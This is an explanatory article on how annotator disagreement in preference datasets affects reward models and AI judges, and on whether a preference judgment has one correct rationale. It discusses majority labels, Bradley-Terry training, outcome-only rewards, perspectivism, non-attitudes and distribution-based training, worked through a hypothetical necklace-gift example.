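# Annotator disagreement and whether a preference judgment has a single correct rationale

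## Preference labels, AI judges and their written reasons

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same item differently. In the development of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the item is often a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. A human annotator picks the better response, and developers use thousands of these choices to train and test judges. A judge is a language model that compares responses and gives a verdict, which is either a choice of one response or a tie. Many judges also write a rationale, the reasons that accompany the verdict. Training normally supplies one correct verdict per pair, but if annotators disagreed about the pair, it is much less clear that it has one correct rationale.

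### How developers collect preference pairs

Human preferences matter most where software cannot check an answer. Software can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but not whether a story is engaging. For open-ended requests, developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

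*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of a public dataset of 40,476 response pairs. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models wrote the two responses to each prompt. Three to five annotators independently compared the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators could not call a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Each annotator also justified the choice in 10 to 50 words.

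The annotators' written guidelines ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length was supposed to decide a comparison only when everything else was equal, and annotators who saw no difference at all had to slightly prefer the shorter response. So a label from this dataset reflects both the annotator's taste and some of the policy of NVIDIA, the company behind the dataset.

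MultiPref, another public dataset, is smaller and did allow ties. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs with four annotations each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight.

The running example here is a MultiPref pair whose prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. Response A gives a numbered list of factors to consider and is 356 words long. Response B says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement over length but doesn't include its annotators' votes, so the three annotators and their votes described here are hypothetical. Annotator 1 picks Response A, while Annotators 2 and 3 pick Response B, though not necessarily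 for the same reasons.

### From several votes to one label

Most training methods need a single answer per pair, so dataset builders combine the votes. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard method is to take the majority label, which is the verdict that most annotators chose. MultiPref's official labels follow this method. For the necklace pair, the majority label is the short response, the same label a unanimous vote would have produced.

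HelpSteer3-Preference uses a stricter rule. It keeps the three scores closest together and removes the pair if those three still differ by more than two points. Otherwise, it averages the three scores and rounds to the nearest whole number. A result of zero counts as a tie. Ties stay in the published data but are not used to train the reward models.

Under this recipe, the three hypothetical annotators would never produce a winner for the necklace pair. If all three felt only a slight preference, their scores would be −1, +1 and +1, and the average of one third would round to zero. If any of them felt more strongly, the scores would lie more than two points apart and the recipe would discard the pair. Adding a fourth annotator could produce a winner, though. With scores of −2, +1, +1 and +2, the recipe drops Annotator 1's −2 as an outlier and records a win for the short response, so the final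 label does not reflect Annotator 1's view.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for their dataset, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They credit the high figure partly to careful recruitment and partly to the removal of outliers and contested pairs. Because the kappa was calculated only on the votes that remained, it is a poor guide to how often people disagreed in the first place.

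Some projects collect only one vote per pair, so their data can't show whether annotators disagree. To imitate typical data collection, the experiments in *ResponseRank* draw one of MultiPref's four annotations at random for training. Drawing one of the three hypothetical votes on the necklace pair in the same way would give the long response a one-in-three chance of becoming the "correct" one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

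A conventional reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. To learn these numbers from comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred. A lead of one point for A gives 0.73, and two points gives 0.88. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability.

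Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it lowers the loss −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response), where log is the natural logarithm. In the necklace pair, the majority label makes the short response the chosen one. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.13 when the short response's reward is two points higher, and 0.02 when it is four points higher. Because the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, the pair taken alone pushes the model towards certainty that anybody would prefer the short response.

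If the model is trained on the three votes separately, the average loss is instead lowest when it assigns the short response a probability of two thirds, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.69 points. A real model has to fit thousands of pairs at once and will not reach exactly that probability, but the separate votes still push it in that direction, which the majority label does not.

### What a generative reward model writes

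*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a scalar approach, in which the model gives a number without reasons, with a generative approach, in which the model writes a critique and a program extracts the score from the text. Here, a generative reward model means a judge that writes a rationale before its verdict and whose verdicts serve as a training signal for another model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) links these models to the wider practice of "LLM-as-a-judge", which also includes judges that only rank chatbots on a benchmark.

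Wang and colleagues' prompt template has their generative reward model analyse each response in turn, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then give the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The ranking has no midpoint, and the template requires the model to rank one response above the other even when their helpfulness scores are equal. Such a judge might give both responses in the necklace pair a 4 and would still have to choose the better one.

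Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, add a first step in which the model writes its own principles for the query, meaning the criteria that a good response should meet. The model then critiques the responses against these principles and scores each from 1 to 10. Repeated runs on the same query produce different principles and different scores, and the method adds up the scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that each principle may represent one perspective on the question. If so, the model's text does contain some variety of viewpoint, which the method then reduces to one total per response.

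AI judges seem to be more accurate when they write before judging. In the HelpSteer3-Preference experiments, the best generative models, judging each pair once, scored 84.2% on the benchmark RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best Bradley-Terry models. The generative models used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgment. These benchmarks mostly pair a correct response with an incorrect one, so the gain is weak evidence about pairs like the necklace pair, where both responses may be free of mistakes.

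### What an outcome-only reward pays for

Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning. The model produces several judgments of the same pair, each judgment earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An outcome-only reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek uses +1 or −1. The NVIDIA team instead subtracted points according to how far the model's scores were from the human ones, with a heavy penalty for breaking the output format. In all of these schemes, the rationale could contain almost anything without changing the reward.

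Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show this with a short piece of algebra. They treat a judgment as a rationale plus a verdict. Averaged over everything the judge might write, the reward is

expected reward = P(verdict matches the label, given the pair)

The rationale has dropped out. Two judges that are equally likely to reach the labelled verdict earn the same reward, however different their reasons.

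For the necklace pair, a judge scores 1 if it writes that the short response answers the question without padding. It also scores 1 if it makes a false claim about the long response, or if it notes that opinions differ and then chooses the short one. A judge that carefully defends the long response scores 0.

An outcome-only reward trains the judge to always announce the majority verdict, even when the labels are individual votes. Two of the three hypothetical votes favor the short response. If the judge picks that response with probability p, and each round of training draws its label at random from the three votes, the expected reward is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), or 1/3 + p/3, which is largest when p equals 1. The Bradley-Terry loss on the same votes is instead smallest when the model gives the short response a two-thirds probability of being preferred.

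An AI judge can also reach the correct verdict by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a hard mathematics problem has so many possible answers that a correct one is difficult to reach by chance, whereas a judge of pairs has only two options. Random guessing would be rewarded half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came with the correct guess. In October 2026, they still described reward for the correct verdict as the typical training method.

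AI judges often reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge prefers the right response because it has bullet points, while the reference reason for preferring it is that it is kind. Lai and colleagues also compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 data, 74.7% and 74.1%. Among their correct verdicts, 59% of the first judge's rationales failed to match the reference reasons, compared with 40% of the second's. When each judge was used as the reward model for training a chatbot, the chatbot trained with the first judge got markedly worse, while the one trained with the second kept improving. Two judges are too few to prove that the rationales caused this difference, but the judges' verdict accuracy gave little indication of it.

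Outcome-only training can also make rationales worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge reproduced. The score fell from about 25% before outcome-only training to 21% after it, while the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

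Both teams responded by rewarding rationales that agree with a reference. Lai and colleagues created their references by having a language model merge the reviews of several HelpSteer3 annotators into one coherent judgment. For their creative-writing test set, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba discarded the examples on which their three annotators disagreed, which left 207 of 350.

The necklace pair would not have passed that second filter, and merging its three hypothetical reviews would mean deciding how to handle Annotator 1's review. The majority label records only that the short response won. It leaves open whether the judge's reasons should explain the two-to-one result, the split, or one annotator's choice.

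## When annotator disagreement is information and when it is error

Annotator 1 preferred the long response in the necklace pair, but the recorded vote doesn't show why. If the vote was a slip, the majority label corrects it and the rationale doesn't need to cover it. If Annotator 1 likes detailed advice, the majority label hides a real difference between people, and the rationale should cover it.

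### Reasons for a split vote

An annotator makes an error when they choose a label for an invalid reason. They might misread the instructions, click the wrong button or overlook a false statement in a long response. More careful work would remove disagreements caused by these errors.

Other disagreements would remain however careful the annotators were. Some texts are ambiguous, meaning their wording supports more than one reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird in a cage that can talk, where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the talker. A prompt can also be clear but underspecified, leaving out something the annotator needs to know. The necklace prompt doesn't mention who will receive the gift, so two annotators with different people in mind could reasonably pick different responses.

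Annotators who read everything the same way may still differ in taste or values. For example, some like a list of factors that others find tiresome, and some want a chatbot to refuse a risky request when others want it to trust the user.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. Annotator 3 may not care which response is chosen and may pick the short one to move on. Even a conscientious annotator with no view has to record a preference when the scale has no tie option, as in HelpSteer3-Preference.

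Whether a vote is an error also depends on what the project asked for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which tells them to apply fixed guidelines. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines let annotators choose by length only when responses are otherwise equal, so an annotator who rejects a more helpful response for being long has broken a rule. The same vote is correct in a project that asks people which response they personally like.

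How annotators label something also depends on what they think the label is for. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description, presumably because a violation could get somebody punished.

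### One hidden true label

Dataset builders traditionally assumed that every item has one true label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. In 1979 Dawid and Skene based a statistical method on this assumption. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as each item's majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular label is true, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

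Suppose the method has estimated that Annotator 1 is right 90% of the time and that Annotators 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time. If either response to the necklace prompt was equally likely to be the true winner beforehand, the three votes have these probabilities:

if the long response is the true winner: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

if the short response is the true winner: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

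The long response therefore has an 80% chance of being the true winner (0.144 out of 0.180), although it lost the vote two to one. When a task has a right answer and annotators differ in skill, this calculation is better than a majority vote.

This model works badly for taste. If 100 annotators, each right 70% of the time, split 60 to 40 on the necklace pair, then under the same assumptions the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)^20, or about 23 million to one. Under the model, the 40 people in the minority are almost certainly mistaken, whereas most people would take the split to mean that tastes differ. An annotator who likes long answers, working among colleagues who like short ones, will also get a low reliability estimate, however consistent they are.

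### Human label variation and perspectivism

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors such as attention slips. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. The variation may come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a difference of opinion, or a question with several correct answers.

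Annotators disagree even in tasks that look objective. In natural language inference, they read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe an item whose premise is that technological advances generally come in waves and whose hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Of 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Neutral is defensible because something can be true of technology in general and not of electronics, but contradiction is harder to defend.

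Plank divides methods for handling such votes into those that resolve the variation and those that embrace it. Researchers resolve it by combining the votes into one label, as Dawid and Skene did, or by discarding items with low agreement. They embrace it by training on the individual votes, or on a single label together with the spread of votes.

Perspectivism is the broader view that annotators' separate labels are worth keeping and using. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish a weak form from a strong one. A weak perspectivist collects many labels for each item but then reduces them to one, usually by some kind of vote. A strong perspectivist keeps all of them through training and evaluation. HelpSteer3-Preference is an example of the weak form.

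The case for the strong form draws on medical diagnosis as well as matters of taste. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and no radiologist agreed with the majority diagnosis in more than 89% of cases. No single radiologist, then, held the full set of majority opinions. Those opinions may still be correct, since a group can be more accurate than its members, but it is misleading to call them "what the experts think."

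Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that strong perspectivism has drawbacks. It needs more annotators, most standard training methods expect one label, and a model is harder to evaluate without one agreed answer. They also list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Without a way to do this, perspectivists will keep annotators' mistakes along with their opinions.

### What preference annotators disagree about

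Zhang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to sort disagreements in preference data. They studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Its public version left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues restored them and released the individual annotations for both datasets.

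A pair counted as a diverging preference if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or only a slight preference. MultiPref records the strength of each preference. HelpSteer2 records scores instead, so a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores counted as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Diverging preferences make up 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

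Agreement between annotators was correspondingly low. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, compared with 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference after its makers removed outliers.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style (the table rows from verbosity to complexity), refusals (the rows from safety to the choice between two refusals) and errors.

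| Cause | What annotators disagreed about, with an example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Whether a chatbot asked to pretend to be a database server should describe itself or show a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give, as in the necklace pair | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two regional hot pots | 20% | 32% |
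| Aesthetic taste | Which of two nonsense-verse recipes is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
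| Refuse or refuse | Which of two rebuffs to a prejudiced question is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. In later experiments, they found that standard reward models do not detect these disagreements.

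The percentages are rough, partly because the researchers often disagreed with each other about why the annotators had disagreed. They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when agreement meant choosing exactly the same set of causes. A measure that gives credit for partly overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points.

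A more serious limitation is that the table does not separate annotation errors from differences in preference. Its "errors" are mistakes in the chatbots' responses. If two annotators split over a response with an invented fact, one may have missed it, which would be an annotation error, or both may have noticed it and cared to different degrees. None of the ten causes is annotator carelessness. The coders worked from the texts, and almost any two responses differ in length or format in a way that could account for a split vote, even when an annotator clicked at random. Xu and colleagues cite this research for the claim that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error, but it shows only that most split votes have a sensible possible explanation. Somebody has to go back to the annotators to learn whether that explanation is true.

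### Annotators who judge their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators, most of them students of computational linguistics, label 500 natural language inference items and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. The annotators could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

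The researchers treated a label as an error if, on a second look, none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation. In one example, the premise is that newspaper inserts may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four later accepted their reasons. A third chose entailment with a muddled explanation, which all four later rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. This annotator later rejected that reasoning, although two of the others accepted it.

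Under the rule, both entailment and contradiction were errors for this item. A rule based on the other annotators' opinions would have kept contradiction. The researchers preferred self-judgment because it resembles an annotator admitting a mistake while discussing a case with others.

Annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 items in the dataset, and 129 of these labels, about 15%, turned out to be errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the errors were removed, and to 0.69 under a stricter test that kept only labels most of the other annotators approved. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, or 1.28 under the stricter test. Error therefore explained much of the disagreement, but a substantial part remained after the errors were removed.

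The items were not typical, since the researchers took them from a collection that people already found contentious. In the second round, annotators read their colleagues' explanations while reviewing their own, so some may have dropped a defensible label because a colleague's argument persuaded them.

The experiment also tested how well a label's unpopularity predicts that it is an error. When the researchers ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors. When they ranked the same labels by the votes of 100 crowdworkers, 35 were. Random guessing would have found about 15, so a rare label is more likely to be an error than a common one. But most of the rare labels were ones that someone was still willing to defend a month later, and a majority vote deletes those labels along with the errors.

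Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a model that has room for both error and variation. In its simpler version, four things shape a label: the item's true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing influences such as tiredness. The fuller version replaces the one true label with a separate truth for each annotator:

annotator i's truth for item j = shared interpretation of item j + annotator i's stable deviation on item j

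On the necklace pair, Annotator 1's liking for detail would be part of the stable deviation, and a misclick would be one of the passing influences. Both could affect the same vote.

They then measured error in two ways. When they counted departures from the consensus label as errors, error depended mostly on the item, with a variance of 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. When they counted labels that the annotator later rejected, the variance was practically zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. Almost anyone could end up outside the consensus on a hard item, but particular annotators tended to take back their own labels. The 1.41 figure is shaky because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that filtering out dissent would remove different votes than filtering out carelessness.

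The contrast was clearer on ambiguous items, where the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher. Part of that difference results from the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Yet the odds that annotators would later reject their own label were about a third lower on the same items.

These studies all concern language inference, where an explanation can be checked against a sentence. Their annotators were not asked to return a month later and defend a preference for a long answer, such as a 356-word one about necklaces.

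### Votes with no preference behind them

Some repeated ratings of chatbot responses are very inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that researchers on both sides of the debate should check that annotators' ratings reflect preferences at all before asking how to combine or preserve those preferences.

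The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 Converse reported that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion, and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such answers from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A constructed preference reflects some of what a person cares about, but a different wording might have produced a different one. Other inconsistencies come from confusion about the task. The judgments that remain after excluding all three are genuine preferences, which can also be more or less settled.

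Researchers searched PRISM for annotators who had rated the same response from the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart, and found 44 cases. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so they always classified greetings as non-attitudes.

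PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, includes equivalent prompts with different wording. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 71%.

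They divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They also simulated panels of five annotators voting on whether each prompt was harmful, and report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's answer for 18.6% of prompts. If this holds generally, many majority labels depend on annotators whose answers may mean very little.

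The number is easy to misread because "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning in this test. The researchers took an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared their spread with the spread of random sets of the same person's ratings. They did not ask anyone to rate the same prompt twice. An annotator who thinks one privacy question is harmless and another is dangerous will have a wide spread, and so will one who answers at random. An annotator who rates everything on a grave theme near 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

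A more detailed count in the appendix supports the same conclusion. The majority answer changed for 17 prompts when the panels contained only consistent annotators, and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. Some reversals therefore happen because removing any half of the annotators can change the result of a close vote.

Even so, the "Hello" ratings are a problem for perspectivism. An annotator's disagreement with themselves can't be a difference between two people's values, and keeping all three scores preserves nothing of interest. A strong rating doesn't guarantee a real view either, since the scores included 10 and 100, which are about as strong as ratings get.

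Perspectivists have a reasonable reply, and much of it predates the challenge. Fleisig and colleagues had already recommended checking whether annotators agree with themselves, instead of removing those who disagree with others. They also point to control questions on which no reasonable person could differ. Both methods catch random answers without penalizing unusual opinions. The model Chew and colleagues use includes both stable differences and momentary noise, so evidence of noise is not evidence against stable differences. In VariErr, variation remained after annotators rejected their own mistakes.

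The challenge is at least as damaging to the majority label. If Annotators 2 and 3 had no view on the necklaces and picked the short response to get on with their work, their votes are non-attitudes and do not outweigh Annotator 1's considered vote. An AI judge trained on the majority label would then learn to give reasons for a preference that none of the annotators had.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend pluralistic methods for responses that pass the consistency checks, and they think comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve reward models. Their data consist of ratings, so the share of non-attitudes among pairwise choices like those in MultiPref is still unknown.

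Consistency checks also fail to detect when annotators interpret an instruction differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answers a month later and pass the check, even though they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions or interviews with the annotators can address this. If consistent annotators are stricter about harm, filtering for consistency also changes which opinions about harm end up in the data, and somebody has to decide whether that change is a correction or a bias.

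### Variation as an end in itself

Most arguments for keeping disagreement are practical. A model that learns from the spread of votes may be more accurate or less overconfident. Xu and colleagues think this is too weak a foundation. In their account, researchers first treated variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve performance. They propose a third stage, which treats variation as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. Chatbots now advise large numbers of people and can influence their political beliefs, and preference data are one of the main ways human values reach these systems. On this view, merging annotators' votes into one label removes some people's values from the data, and that loss matters even if accuracy stays the same.

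Treating variation as valuable in itself closes a gap in the practical argument. If variation were worth keeping only because it raised a benchmark score, a developer could drop it as soon as the score stopped rising, and most benchmarks compare a model with a single correct label anyway. But this doesn't settle which variation is valuable. The wrong clicks and the three ratings of "Hello" hardly qualify. Xu and colleagues exclude errors from their definition of variation, but concede that nobody can yet reliably tell the two apart, even with annotators' written reasons. They also separate variation from ties. If all three annotators called the necklace pair a tie, they would all be indifferent, so there would be no disagreement to preserve.

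Xu and colleagues' position still allows some systems to make a decision. They suggest that an AI system could give a single verdict and record the dissenting views, just as a court has to issue one ruling but can publish the dissents next to it.

Preference datasets mostly lack rules about who may disagree. This is the main worry of Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism but observe that perspectivist researchers often avoid saying whose views should count and how much disagreement is acceptable. A picture of a painted bird may deserve the label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Someone has to decide which labels are acceptable, and that is much harder for hate speech or a chatbot's refusals. When nobody decides openly, the answer depends on who happened to take the annotation job.

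Counting every vote equally is also a choice. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from democratic annotation, where everyone's opinion has the same weight, to expert annotation, where only some people's opinions count. Medical questions belong near the expert end, while a community's rules are for all its members to decide. They want expertise to include lived experience. An annotator from a group that a slur targets may give a rating far from the average because they understand the slur better than the other annotators do. That rating is biased in the statistical sense, even though the prejudice may be in the other annotators' ratings.

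Personalization could give Annotator 1 long answers and Annotator 2 short ones, and for necklaces this may well be enough. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that personalization would also supply misinformation to people who already believe it, so developers would still have to decide which differences a system should cater to.

They ask dataset builders to write such decisions down so that other people can dispute them. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines state their rule on length, so anyone who thinks brevity deserves more weight can object to it. A majority vote on the necklace pair would also make the short answer correct, but it would leave Annotator 1 no rule to dispute.

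## Representing disagreement as a distribution of verdicts

The majority label on the necklace pair leaves out Annotator 1's vote. We can keep it by recording the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each verdict. Here one third chose the long response, two thirds chose the short one and nobody called a tie. A judge can learn to predict these shares instead of a single winner, but the shares alone don't show why the votes differ.

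### Training on the label distribution

If N people label a pair, the share for each verdict i is

p_i = (number of annotators who chose verdict i) / N

The judge gives its own probability, q_i, to each verdict. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the human shares:

KL = sum over verdicts of p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. On the necklace pair, it is 0.06 for a judge that gives the short response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.40 at 95%, and 0.91 at 99%. It grows without limit as the judge's probability for a verdict that somebody chose approaches zero.

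Training on KL divergence has the same effect as training on each vote separately with the logarithmic loss used for Bradley-Terry models. The two losses differ by a term that depends only on the votes. Both therefore push the judge towards two thirds on the necklace pair.

However, three votes are a poor estimate of what people in general think. If 60% of possible annotators would prefer the short response, a random group of three would still favor the long one by majority 35% of the time. ChaosNLI, a language inference dataset with 100 human labels per item, shows the problem in practice. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) notes that ChaosNLI's majority labels differ from the original ones on 25% of the items selected from one older dataset and 32% of those from another.

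### Why squared error rewards the true share

A judge can also learn the true share from single votes if the scoring rule is right. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers the short response and the judge reports a probability q. One randomly chosen annotator then votes. The judge's penalty is (1 − q)² if the vote is for the short response and q² if it is for the long one. On average, the penalty is

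p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The judge can't change the last term, p(1 − p), which comes from disagreement between people. The other term, (q − p)², is zero only when q equals p, so the judge does best by reporting the true share. On the necklace pair, the average loss is 0.22 for reporting two thirds and 0.33 for reporting certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and logarithmic loss is another example.

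Some similar penalties lack this property, as does an outcome-only reward. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and the vote, its average is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p is above one half, this average falls as q rises, so the best report is 1. For the necklace pair, reporting two thirds gives an average penalty of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for reporting 1.

The judge also has to be trained on individual votes, because a judge trained on majority labels learns to predict the majority's choice. If 60% of people prefer the short response and each label is the majority of three votes, the judge scores best by predicting about 65%. With larger groups of voters, that figure approaches 100%.

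### What a 60/40 split leaves out

Suppose 100 annotators compare the necklace responses and 60 prefer the short one. This could happen in at least two ways. Every annotator might be unsure and have a 60% chance of picking the short response, or 60 annotators might always pick the short response and the other 40 always pick the long one.

A Bradley-Terry model fits both cases with the same reward gap, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The label distribution is also the same. Asking the same people again would tell the cases apart:

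| | Every annotator is unsure | Two groups are certain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the short response | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry reward gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Chance that two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, makes the same point with variances. For a given item, the variance of a single label is the noise within each annotator plus the real differences between annotators. If each person labels the item only once, we can observe only the sum. Lail doesn't need to separate the two, because collecting more labels reduces neither. But the difference matters to anyone who has to explain why annotators split. When the split comes from noise, everyone finds the responses nearly equal, and when it comes from real differences, the responses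 suit different people.

Annotators who label the same pair twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more certain than they are. Researchers also can't compare an annotator's repeated labels using the existing MultiPref and HelpSteer2 votes, because each vote on a pair came from a different annotator.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of how a conventional reward model handles disagreement. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. This includes the annotator's identity, momentary noise in a person's judgment, and differences in instructions, such as when some annotators judge helpfulness and others judge harm.

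A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons from annotators who disagree provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of options is compared equally often, and that the model is flexible enough to give each option any reward.

Ranking responses by their average win rate can produce a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose that a third response to the necklace prompt is a rambling version of the long one. Sixty percent of annotators rank the short response first, the long one second and the rambling one last. The other 40% rank the long response first, the rambling one second and the short one last. The short response wins 60% of its comparisons. The long response wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the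 rambling one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the long response first, although 60% of annotators prefer the short one.

The 40% could also produce this result by lying. If they preferred the short response to the rambling one and said so, the short response would win 80% of its comparisons on average and come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives annotators this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

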